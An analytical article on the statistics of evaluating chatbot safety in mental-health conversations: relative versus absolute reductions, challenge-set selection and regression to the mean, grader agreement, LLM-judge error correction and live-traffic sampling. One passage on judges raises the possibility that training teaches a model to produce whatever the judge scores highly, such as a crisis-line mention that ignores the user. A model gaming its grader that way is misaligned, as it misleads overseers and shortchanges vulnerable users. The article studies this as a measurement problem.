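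The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio p₁/p₀, whose standard error is √[(1 − p₀)/(np₀) + (1 − p₁)/(np₁)], where n is the number of replies per model. Here the standard error is about 0.117, which gives a 95% interval of about 23% to 51% for the relative reduction. If GPT-4o's rate were only 10%, the interval would run from a 3% increase to a 64% reduction, so the clinicians' grades would be consistent with no change.

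This calculation also assumes that the replies are independent. If several came from the same conversation or answered versions of the same prompt, the 338 replies would carry less information than 338 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error here were twice the calculated one, the interval would widen to between 4% and 61%.

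A paired comparison, like the one in OpenAI's May 2026 system card, could make the estimate more precise. Miller recommends this design because different models tend to do badly on the same questions. If the clinicians graded both models on the same conversations, and the grades had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to between 28% and 48%. OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians graded the same conversations for both models. Omitting this kind of information is common. *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents software for such calculations, notes that researchers have largely reported evaluation results without error bars.

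### The case for relative figures

Relative reductions have an advantage when baseline risks differ between groups. Colnet and colleagues give the example of drugs for high blood pressure, which cut strokes by about 40% in patients at moderate risk and in those at mild risk. Preventing one stroke required treating 13 patients in the first group and 167 in the second. A doctor who knows a patient's risk can apply the 40% to it, whereas the absolute reduction from one group would be badly wrong for the other.

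This pattern seems to be common in medicine. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, examined 64,929 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies. In about 40% of them, absolute differences were less consistent across studies than relative measures, while the reverse held in only 10% to 15%. They present this only as supporting evidence, because the measures of consistency have flaws. Colnet and colleagues are more skeptical on theoretical grounds, showing that relative measures carry over easily only in special cases, such as when a treatment has the same proportional effect in every group.

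A filter that caught 65% of bad replies of every kind would give the same relative reduction on any mix of conversations. A model update probably fixes some kinds of failure more than others, so its relative reduction will depend on the mix. OpenAI's own results provide a rough test. The October update's relative reductions were larger on the challenge sets than in live traffic (89% against 65% for psychosis and mania, 94% against about 80% for emotional reliance). The relative reductions did not carry over exactly, but the absolute reductions would probably have carried over much less well. The psychosis score rose by 65 points on the challenge set, and the failure rate in live traffic could not have fallen that far unless the August model had been failing in at least 65% of such conversations.

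Absolute figures can also mislead when given alone. A drop of 0.65 percentage points from a 1% baseline sounds trivial, but in the example above it means 7,800 fewer undesired responses a week. Farmer and colleagues accept that a relative figure may be appropriate when a risk is small but severe and easy to reduce, as by wearing a seat belt. CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting clinical trials, recommends giving both measures.

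Companies may also want to protect sensitive data. Because OpenAI has already published the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, a baseline rate would let anyone estimate how many bad replies those users receive. A company facing dozens of lawsuits has an obvious reason to avoid that, and a relative figure lets it report progress without revealing the number. Companies have better reasons to keep detailed breakdowns secret, since these might identify people in small groups or reveal which requests get past the safeguards. But a single rate for more than a million people would do neither. If a company considers even that too sensitive, it could publish a range, such as "between 1% and 2%", which would show whether the weekly count is closer to 4,200 or 42,000.

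## How test conversations are chosen

OpenAI publishes absolute failure rates for its automated tests, but they cannot replace the missing baseline. The August version of GPT-5 scored 27% on the psychosis and mania test, which is a failure rate of 73%. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average live traffic, so the 73% is not an estimate of how often users with delusions got a bad reply. At Slingshot AI, a company that makes a mental-health chatbot, failure rates on test sets for suicide and self-injury were far higher than in real use.

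Companies have a good reason to pick hard cases, because a random sample would contain too few failures to compare models. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of a million messages would contain about 100 of them. If the model handled 98 of those well, the two failures would be too few to tell whether the next version was any better. OpenAI's challenge set has more than 1,000 conversations, and the August model failed over 700 of them. With a set that large, sampling error changes the score by only about 3 percentage points either way, much less than OpenAI's choice of conversations does.

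### Keeping the prompts a model failed

Suppose two identical models each have a 30% chance of failing any of 10,000 prompts. A tester takes the roughly 3,000 prompts that the first model failed and gives them to the second, which fails about 900 of them. The second model appears to fail 70% less often, although the two are the same. Statisticians call this tendency for results chosen for being extreme to be less extreme the next time regression to the mean.

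Some prompts cause failures more often than others. If prompt i has a probability pᵢ of producing a failure, an identical model will fail on a share E[p²]/E[p] of the selected prompts, where E is the average over all the original prompts. When every prompt has the same 30% chance, that share is 30%. If 2,000 prompts instead produce failures 90% of the time and the other 8,000 do so 15% of the time, the overall rate is still 30%, but the identical model fails on 60% of the selected prompts, so it looks 40% better instead of 70%. The apparent improvement disappears only if each prompt either always produces a failure or never does.

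A tester can remove the effect of luck by running the old model again on the selected prompts and using its new replies as the baseline. In the first example, the old model would then fail about 900 of the 3,000, just like the second model. OpenAI seems to have done something like this, because it says it ran the two new tests on the August model retrospectively. When it scored that model again in November, the result on psychosis and mania barely changed, which suggests that luck had little to do with the low score. The emotional-reliance score rose by 18 points, which may be due to regression to the mean or to a change in the test or the grader.

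A second run still uses prompts on which the old model was weak. Suppose half of the 10,000 prompts involve a belief that someone is watching the user, and half involve reckless plans during mania. The old model fails 50% of the prompts about being watched and 10% of those about reckless plans, and the new model's rates are reversed. The old model's 3,000 failures will include about 2,500 prompts about being watched and 500 about reckless plans. If both models then answer those 3,000 prompts afresh, the old one fails about 1,300 and the new one about 500. The new model appears to fail 62% less often, even though both models fail 30% of the full set.

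Selection is probably not the main explanation for OpenAI's October gains, since the live-traffic estimates and Transluce's simulations are both evidence of real progress. But it may have inflated the gains on the challenge sets. In the addendum, failures fell by about 90% or more on the two new tests. The largest fall on any of the 11 older tests in the same table was 58%, and the October model did slightly worse than the August one on extremism. Selection and an update aimed at mental health would each produce this pattern, and both probably contributed.

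The way conversations were selected could also help explain why the clinicians, who used GPT-4o as the baseline, found smaller gains than the automated tests did. If most of the clinicians' conversations were chosen because the August model had failed on them, GPT-4o would have performed better on them than the August model did. OpenAI does not say where the clinicians' conversations came from.

The problem can recur with each new model. OpenAI designs its tests so that scores do not "saturate" near perfection, and it therefore has to find harder cases as its models improve. If those cases come from the latest model's failures, the next model starts with an advantage. This advantage does not always lead to a higher score, since GPT-5.6 Sol still did worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. It would be fairer to include prompts that either model failed, or to choose prompts by topic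 before any model has answered them.

### One guide for training and testing

OpenAI says its taxonomies help it teach the model and track its performance. Using one standard for both makes sense, because a company should train its model to do what it considers right. But any mistake or omission in a taxonomy then affects both the training and the test, so the test cannot reveal it.

Suppose that clinicians who had never seen the taxonomy would object to 100 of a model's 1,000 replies. Of these, 80 have a fault that the taxonomy lists, and 20 have one it omits, such as a referral so abrupt that the user stops writing. Training then eliminates 70 of the 80. The company reports a fall from 80 to 10, or 88%, while the clinicians would count a fall from 100 to 30, or 70%. If the training also made the model refer people more often, producing 15 more abrupt referrals, the clinicians would count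 a fall of only 55%, while the company would still report 88%.

Clinicians who grade the models' replies can catch such omissions, but only if they use their own judgment. Some members of OpenAI's network may have both written ideal responses and rated the models' replies. A grader who helped write the ideal responses will probably apply the same assumptions when grading. Outside tests with separately written standards are a better check on the taxonomy.

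A more serious problem is that a company might train its model on the test conversations or close variants of them. The model could then learn good replies to those conversations without getting much better at handling new ones. OpenAI did not say in its October documents whether it kept its training and test conversations separate.

### What red-teaming can show

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model fail. This is probably the best way to find problems that nobody thought to test for. A single failure is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard always works, and it gives the developer something specific to fix.

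Red-teaming cannot show how often the failure happens to users, because the sample consists of whatever the testers chose to try. If a team makes 500 attempts and gets 40 bad replies, the 8% rate depends on the team's skill and persistence as well as the model. A better team might get 30% from the same model, while ordinary users might run into the failure once in 100,000 relevant messages. Even that rate could matter in a product as large as ChatGPT, where roughly 9 million messages a week show signs of suicidal thoughts and about 90 of them would get bad replies.

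Comparisons over time are also difficult. If the team finds 40 failures in one model and 10 in the next, the new model may be safer, or the testers may have had less time. Replaying the 40 conversations that made the old model fail favors the new model, because they were selected for the old model's weaknesses. Searching both models afresh with equal effort would be fairer.

Simulated users make it easier to repeat such a search. OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) includes mental-health tests with adversarial simulated users. Transluce used 157 simulated users, many of them designed as difficult edge cases. Every model talks to the same characters, so these tests can show which model handles difficult users better. The failure rates still depend on how difficult the designers made the characters.

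### Turning test results into a rate

A company can estimate the overall rate of bad replies from separate tests if it knows how common each kind of conversation is. It first divides relevant traffic into groups, which statisticians call strata. The overall rate is then

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where each w is a group's share of traffic and each r is the failure rate in that group. The shares must add up to 1. Here is an invented example:

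| Kind of conversation | Share of relevant traffic | Old model's failure rate | New model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open statements of distress | 70% | 1% | 1% |
| Indirect hints | 25% | 6% | 4% |
| Long conversations about a delusion | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| **All relevant traffic** | **100%** | **4.2%** | **2.1%** |

The old model's overall rate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 6% + 0.05 × 40%, or 4.2%. The new model's is 2.1%, so users get half as many bad replies. A company that tested only the conversations about delusions would report an 80% reduction. One that tested equal numbers of all three kinds and took a simple average would report 72%.

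The method works only if the test conversations within each group are typical of that group. Putting a failure rate from a challenge set into the formula would give an estimate far too high, even with perfect weights. With 500 test conversations of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the new model's 2.1% would be about 0.8 points. About two-thirds of the variance would come from the open statements of distress, because they make up so much of the traffic. A company that spends nearly all its effort on hard cases will therefore learn little about the overall rate.

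OpenAI has published some of the information needed for the weights. It estimates that signs of heightened emotional attachment appear in 0.03% of messages, suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05%, and psychosis or mania in 0.01%. Its challenge sets do not follow these proportions, since OpenAI says the set for each category has more than 1,000 conversations. Because the categories overlap, OpenAI would have to assign each message to one group before using the formula. Most importantly, it would need failure rates for typical conversations in each group.

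A model's replies also vary with its settings. In its August 2026 system card, OpenAI says it runs its mental-health tests at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of usage. That is sensible if a company reports only one result, but users who choose slower settings may get different replies, as GPT-5 Thinking's low score on psychosis and mania showed. A company could include the slower settings too by treating each setting as a separate group.

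### When a test finds no failures

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 independent conversations without a failure, one can be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If ChatGPT gave one reply to each of the estimated 1.2 million people who express suicidal intent to it each week, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 1,200 bad replies.

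The rule requires trials that are independent and drawn at random from the conversations of interest. Running 30 prompts 100 times each produces 3,000 replies but does not meet that requirement. Suppose the model always fails in 5% of the situations that users bring to it and never fails in the rest. The chance that 30 randomly chosen prompts miss all of the failing situations is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. In that case, the tester would see 3,000 good replies, and repeating the same prompts more times would not reveal the failures.

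A standard correction divides the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repetitions per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outcomes of replies to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 replies count as about 275 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 59, and the limit is 5%. If the prompt completely determines the outcome, they count as only 30, and the limit is 10%. A tester cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so a cautious one would use the number of prompts as the sample size.

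Repeating a prompt is still useful because a chatbot's replies vary, and a prompt that gets a safe reply 99 times may fail on the hundredth. Repetition measures how reliable the model is on the chosen prompts, but a tester needs more prompts to learn about other situations. The same applies to simulated users. Transluce generated 50,000 conversations using 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI systems, or about four conversations per user for each version. For a question about how one version treats different kinds of people, the sample size is closer to 157 than to 50,000.

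### MentalHealthBench

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open test developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. OpenAI says most earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. MentalHealthBench also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and helping someone else through a hard time.

DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an AI-generated news brief, reports that the test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 grading criteria, or about four per conversation, and that the clinicians came from 22 countries. The conversations range from non-acute concerns to emergencies, and the users include teenagers, adults and caregivers. OpenAI now includes a section on the test in its system cards, such as the one for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*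 (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

Synthetic conversations let a company publish a realistic test without exposing anyone's private messages, and they can cover situations that are rare in any sample of real conversations. But the designers decide how many emergencies to include, so the overall score doesn't estimate the failure rate in real use any better than a challenge-set score does.

The criteria also carry different weights, so a score is hard to translate into a number of bad replies. Suppose a conversation has three criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points. A reply that meets the first two earns 80%. If the 2-point criterion was to ask whether the user is in danger, a clinician might still judge the reply a failure. Someone who wants to know how often a model makes serious mistakes should look at the results for individual criteria as well as the total.

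When a company publishes a test openly, outsiders can read and dispute the criteria, look for missing conditions, run competitors' models, replace the LLM judge, and calculate error bars that the company left out. They can't do any of this with the tests behind the October 2025 claim unless OpenAI releases the conversations.

Outsiders have already used HealthBench, an earlier open test from OpenAI with 5,000 health conversations and grading criteria from physicians. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find the conversations relevant to mental health. Clinicians then checked the selection in two blinded rounds, with some clearly irrelevant conversations mixed in to test the reviewers. This left 610 conversations, or 12.2% of the original set. They were selected by topic, so the set did not disadvantage any particular model by collecting its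 failures.

Flathers and colleagues then tested 20 models with three LLM judges from different companies. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.92 (a measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 means the same order). This means any two judges disagreed about the order of at most about eight of the 190 possible pairs of models. Two models showed measurable refusal behavior. The leading models were statistically tied, so a developer that claimed first place on this test would need to explain why its lead was more than noise.

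Outsiders could also use MentalHealthBench to estimate how often a model fails in live traffic. They could group its conversations by severity, measure the model's failure rate in each group, and weight those rates by each group's share of live traffic, which OpenAI could supply. The estimate's accuracy would still depend on how closely the synthetic conversations resemble real ones. But publishing a few traffic shares would reveal much less about users than publishing their conversations.

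### Hidden and refreshed test sets

Once a test is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. Copies and discussions of the test spread across the web, where developers collect training data. A high score on an old public test is therefore weaker evidence than the same score when the test was first released.

Keeping some of the test conversations hidden helps show how much of a model's improvement comes from familiarity with the test. If its score rises from 60% to 90% on the public part but only from 60% to 70% on a hidden part of the same difficulty, about 20 of the 30 points probably come from familiarity with the public part. The hidden part is most convincing when someone other than the developer keeps it. Even then, running the test through a company's own service sends the company the prompts, so it would have to agree not to store them or train on them. The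 public also cannot check whether hidden conversations are realistic or the criteria are fair. Publishing part of the test and moving old hidden conversations into the public part would reduce this problem.

Another option is to generate new conversations for every test. In *MINDEVAL* (2025), a test of mental-health support over several turns, a language model plays a patient with a set personality, backstory and goal. The model being tested plays the clinician, and an LLM judge scores it from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The tested model cannot memorize the conversations in advance because they do not exist until the test runs, and others can repeat the test because its design is published. But a developer could use the simulator to generate practice conversations, and the model might then become good at talking to that simulator instead of to people. Periodically changing the model that plays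 the patient would make this harder.

Refreshing a test also means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. OpenAI gets around this by running older models on its current tests, which works as long as the new conversations don't come mainly from one model's failures. A company could also keep a fixed, hidden set of older conversations in every edition. If a model's score fell on the new conversations but stayed the same on the fixed ones, the new conversations would probably be harder. A fall on both would suggest that the model had become worse, provided the grader had not changed.

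## How far the graders can be trusted

Every failure rate depends on a clinician or an LLM judge to decide which replies are bad. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its clinicians reached the same conclusion about a reply 71% to 77% of the time, and called this "fair" reliability. That figure overstates how reliable the graders are, because two graders who pass most replies will often agree by chance.

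### What 74% agreement means

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two clinicians each pass 70% of replies and agree on 74% of them. By chance, both would pass 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and both would fail 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so chance agreement (pₑ) is 58%. Kappa is then (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.38. On a common verbal scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 counts as "fair", which may be why OpenAI chose that word.

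Kappa depends heavily on the pass rate, which OpenAI did not publish. With 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if each clinician passed half the replies, but about zero if each passed 85%.

In the 70% example, the clinicians would both pass 57 of every 100 replies, both fail 17, and split on 26. When one failed a reply, the other would agree only 57% of the time. They therefore agree least about failures, which matter most to a claim about undesired responses.

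*MHSafeEval* (2026) shows such a gap between raw agreement and kappa. Two experts and a language model judged whether a counselor's replies in 100 dialogues were harmful. The model agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

### Why clinicians disagree

Adding more clinicians will average out the errors if they disagree because they are tired or careless, but it won't help if they have different ideas of what a good reply is.

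In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found mostly the second kind of disagreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models on eight factors, using shared instructions. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about ADHD. The differences were consistent, and raters differed by up to 1.69 points on average on a five-point scale. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context.

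Three psychiatrists are a small sample, and other studies have found much better agreement. In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 100 mental-health professionals rate answers to questions from a public counseling forum, and measured reliability of 0.72 to 0.83. Those questions covered topics such as parenting and relationships as well as depression, and the answers varied widely in quality, which probably made agreement easier. The two raters in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* reached a kappa of 0.80 on replies to users with signs of psychosis. They answered narrow questions that the researchers had refined on practice cases.

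But good agreement shows only that graders apply a standard in the same way, and the standard may be contested. The psychosis criteria penalize replies that challenge a delusion, give any actionable advice or encourage the user to keep talking. OpenAI's October announcement includes a model reply to a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply tells the user no aircraft can do this, suggests grounding exercises and says "Let's keep talking." It would apparently fail three of the seven criteria, although clinicians helped develop both standards.

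A company can still show improvement when its clinicians disagree about how many replies are bad. If a strict clinician fails 40% of the old model's replies and 20% of the new one's, and a lenient clinician fails 10% and 5%, both have found a 50% reduction. But the same clinicians need to grade both models, or a change in the panel could be mistaken for a change in the model. Publishing the reduction each clinician found would show whether the result depends on one school of thought.

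### Whether graders know which model they are grading

Clinicians who know which reply comes from the new model may grade it more generously, particularly if they helped to improve that model. Clinical trials often deal with this by blinding assessors, which means hiding from them which treatment each patient received. OpenAI's announcement does not say whether its clinicians knew which model wrote each reply.

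Blinding graders is easy enough that several academic studies have done it. Li and colleagues put the answers in random order and did not tell the professionals that language models had written some. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists knew that all the replies came from language models but not which model had written each one.

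Removing the model's name may not blind the graders, because a clinician who uses ChatGPT every day could recognize GPT-4o by its style. A company could ask graders to guess which model wrote each reply and report how often they were right. If they did much better than chance, the blinding failed.

### An LLM judge against clinicians

Clinicians are too slow and expensive to grade every reply, so companies rely on LLM judges for most of their figures. VERA-MH, an open suicide-risk test created by the mental-health company Spring Health, has one of the more thorough published checks of such a judge. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) describes how Spring Health researchers simulated 90 conversations, with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 each playing the chatbot in 30. The simulated users were based on ten characters, whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate.

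Six clinicians graded the conversations, three to each, without knowing which chatbot they were rating. On each of the test's five points, they chose between "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa that works for more than two graders. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This can happen because a single answer on the rating form can move a conversation from the best rating to the worst.

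With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.87). Three other judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. This is a large improvement on the early version described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025). That version's judge matched individual clinicians on only 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the point being rated, and tended to be more lenient than they were. Belli and colleagues credit much of the later consistency to breaking the standard into narrow questions.

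High overall agreement can hide missed failures. The majority rating from clinicians was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases, and the judges identified 77% to 85% of them. Accuracy also seemed to depend on which chatbot was being graded. As a judge, GPT-4o had an agreement of 0.92 with the clinicians on its own conversations but 0.71 on Gemini 3's. The other judges showed a similar pattern, so favoritism toward its own replies is probably not the main reason. Longer and more complex replies may be harder to grade, since clinicians were less consistent on them in practice sessions. With 30 conversations per chatbot, these differences are tentative, but they suggest that a company should not assume a judge tested on an old model will be equally accurate on a new one.

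On a five-point scale, clinicians rated the simulated users' realism at an average of 3.4 for how they presented their problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. Clinicians often found the users repetitive. Their ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, but their ratings of how openly the user disclosed that risk matched only 37% of the time. The mismatch on disclosure is a serious weakness because people who only hint at suicidal thoughts are among the hardest for a chatbot to recognize.

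Spring Health has since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already said, and the current version of VERA-MH has 100 characters instead of ten. The claim that VERA-MH is accurate still relies on the study of the earlier version. All of that study's authors and clinicians worked for Spring Health, so clinicians trained elsewhere might agree less with each other and with the judge. Bentley acknowledges both limitations and calls for further validation.

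### LLM judges against each other

The three judges in HealthBench-Psych graded the same replies and ranked the models almost identically, but Flathers and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave much higher scores than the other two, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 0.598 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 0.689 with Gemini.

If a company switched its grader from GPT-4.1 to Gemini between reports, it could show GPT-5.5's shortfall from a perfect score dropping from 40% to 31%, a relative reduction of 23%, with no change in the model. Comparisons between models are much safer when the same grader scores both.

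Clinicians chose the conversations but did not grade the replies, so the near-identical rankings do not show that the judges were right. The results also provide little evidence about suicide and self-harm, which were the main subject of only 19 of the test's 610 conversations.

Judges can agree with each other and still miss faults that clinicians notice. Li and colleagues asked nine language models to rate the answers that their professionals had graded. All nine gave every source the lowest possible toxicity rating, even though the professionals had flagged some answers as harmful or inappropriate. In a later test, clinicians wrote 120 questions designed to provoke particular faults, such as recommending a specific medication. The best of eight judges had an F1 score of 0.50, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of real faults that a judge catches with the share of its flags that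 are correct. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

A majority vote among several judges is not necessarily more accurate than the best single judge. In the psychosis study, the three judges had kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 against the human consensus, and their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74. Voting corrects mistakes that only one judge makes, but not those that most of them share.

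### What grading errors do to a claimed reduction

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of undesired responses that it fails, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. If the true rate of undesired responses is π, the judge will report a rate of

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Solving for π gives

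π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a set of replies that people have also graded.

Suppose a judge reports that undesired responses fell from 20% to 8%. It has a specificity of 95% for both models and a sensitivity of 90% for the old one. The true reduction depends on how many of the new model's failures it catches:

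| | Old model | New model | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the judge reports | 20% | 8% | 60% |
| Corrected, if it catches 90% of the new model's failures | 17.6% | 3.5% | 80% |
| Corrected, if it catches 60% | 17.6% | 5.5% | 69% |
| Corrected, if it catches 30% | 17.6% | 12% | 32% |

If the judge is equally accurate on both models, it understates the improvement. It wrongly fails 5% of acceptable replies from either model, and these false alarms make up more than half of the 8% failure rate it reports for the new model. But an update might fix the obvious failures and leave the subtle ones, which are harder for the judge to catch. In that case, the reported 60% improvement overstates the real one if the judge catches fewer than about 47% of the new model's failures.

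Small errors in specificity also change the result substantially. If sensitivity is 90% for both models, the true reduction is 71% at a specificity of 97%, but 92% at a specificity of 93%. The problem gets worse as failures become rarer, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the responses the judge flags. The detectors that companies use to find sensitive conversations in live traffic have the same problem.

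Clinicians make errors too, which might help explain why they found smaller gains than OpenAI's automated tests did. If two clinicians each misjudge 15% of replies at random, they will agree about 74% of the time. Suppose such clinicians marked 40% of GPT-4o's replies on psychosis and mania as failing, and 24.4% of the October model's, which matches the 39% reduction the clinicians found. Correcting for their errors would give failure rates of about 36% and 13%, a reduction of 62%. This assumes that each reply has a correct grade and that clinicians miss it by accident. If they disagree on principle, as Jafari and colleagues found, there is no single true failure rate.

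The correction also fails when a judge misses every defect. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a judge flagged no defects in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected estimate was zero or less.

### Judges with ties to the model

A judge from the same company as the model may have learned from similar data and feedback, so it may score the same phrases highly and miss the same faults. Language models may also rate their own writing more highly. The psychosis study therefore used only judges that had not written any of the replies.

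So far, there is only weak evidence that AI judges favor their own maker's models when grading mental-health responses. In HealthBench-Psych, Gemini seemed to favor Google's models, but it graded all the models generously. After Flathers and colleagues corrected for how strict each judge was, none of the three judges showed measurable favoritism. They call this evidence suggestive because it comes from only three judges.

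A shared taxonomy is probably the bigger concern, because training may teach the model to produce whatever the judge scores highly, such as a mention of a crisis line in a reply that otherwise ignores what the user said. The new model's remaining failures would then be the ones the judge is worst at detecting, as in the lower rows of the table. A judge from another company would have the same problem if it applied the same taxonomy.

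### Correcting the judge with a human-graded sample

A company can measure these errors by having blinded clinicians grade a random sample of the replies the judge has graded. The sample has to include replies the judge passed, because reviewing only the ones it failed would reveal false alarms but none of the harmful replies it missed.

Suppose clinicians grade 1,000 of the new model's replies and find 55 undesired responses. The judge flagged 33 of those and 47 acceptable replies, for a total of 80, so its failure rate in the sample is 8%, which is 2.5 points too high. If its rate for a full set of 50,000 replies is also 8%, the corrected rate is 5.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points.

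This judge is so inaccurate that the clinicians' 1,000 grades would be slightly more precise without it, with a margin of 1.4 points. The PPI++ method gives the judge's grades less weight when they are less informative, which would reduce the margin to about 1.3 points. The LLM judge adds little precision here, and the company would need many human grades to measure a low failure rate well.

A judge's errors need to be measured on a separate sample for each model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of measuring a judge's errors on one model and applying the correction to another. Any difference in the judge's accuracy between the two models biases the comparison, and the bias grows as the judge gets worse. In a test with exam questions, this shortcut picked the wrong model as the better one with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting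 the judge's accuracy separately for each model, with confidence intervals.

A corrected rate is only as reliable as the clinicians' grades, so a company should also publish how often the clinicians agreed with each other and how many replies of each kind they passed. OpenAI may already have much of the data it needs, because its clinicians have graded more than 1,800 replies. If its LLM judge graded the same replies, the company could report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, at least on conversations like the ones the clinicians graded.

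## Measurements in real conversations

A company that grades only test conversations may learn little about its users, even if it has checked its graders carefully. Live traffic is the most relevant evidence because it contains the situations people actually bring to a chatbot, in their real proportions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared challenge-set scores with live ChatGPT traffic for nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5 model to the next. The challenge-set scores correctly indicated the direction of the change in only seven of those cases. In three of the other six, neither model had failed a single test conversation in the challenge set.

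Self-harm was not among the 13, because its live rate changed less:

| Model (Thinking version) | Undesired responses on self-harm, per 100,000 live replies | Failure rate on the self-harm challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.5 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 1.3% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate fell by 75% on the challenge set and by 34% in live traffic. The live samples contained only about 11 failures from GPT-5 and 26 from GPT-5.4, so the 95% interval for the live change runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of about a third. The improvement may well be real, but the live data are not enough to confirm it.

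These rates cover only the slower Thinking models, so they do not provide the baseline missing from OpenAI's October 2025 announcement, which was about the default model.

Live traffic is also the hardest evidence to check. Outsiders cannot draw a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI could not publish one without exposing its users. Researchers who rely on chat logs from individual users get far less data. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 391,000 messages from only 19 people. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusions, but there was too little data to tell whether it did better than GPT-4o.

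Even OpenAI's researchers saw only some of the conversations. Williams and colleagues excluded users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People who confide suicidal thoughts may be more likely than others to choose the private settings, so the sample may miss some of the most important conversations.

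### How common the conversations are

OpenAI published estimates of how often each kind of conversation occurs. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the weekly shares into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
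| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI calls these figures initial estimates that may "change materially" as its methods and its users change, and they are not diagnoses. It also warns that its system has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. Similarly, an accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

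OpenAI does not say whether it corrected the estimates for such errors. If 0.01% is the uncorrected share of messages that its system flagged for psychosis or mania, the system must wrongly flag fewer than one ordinary message in 10,000, because otherwise the false alarms alone would exceed that share.

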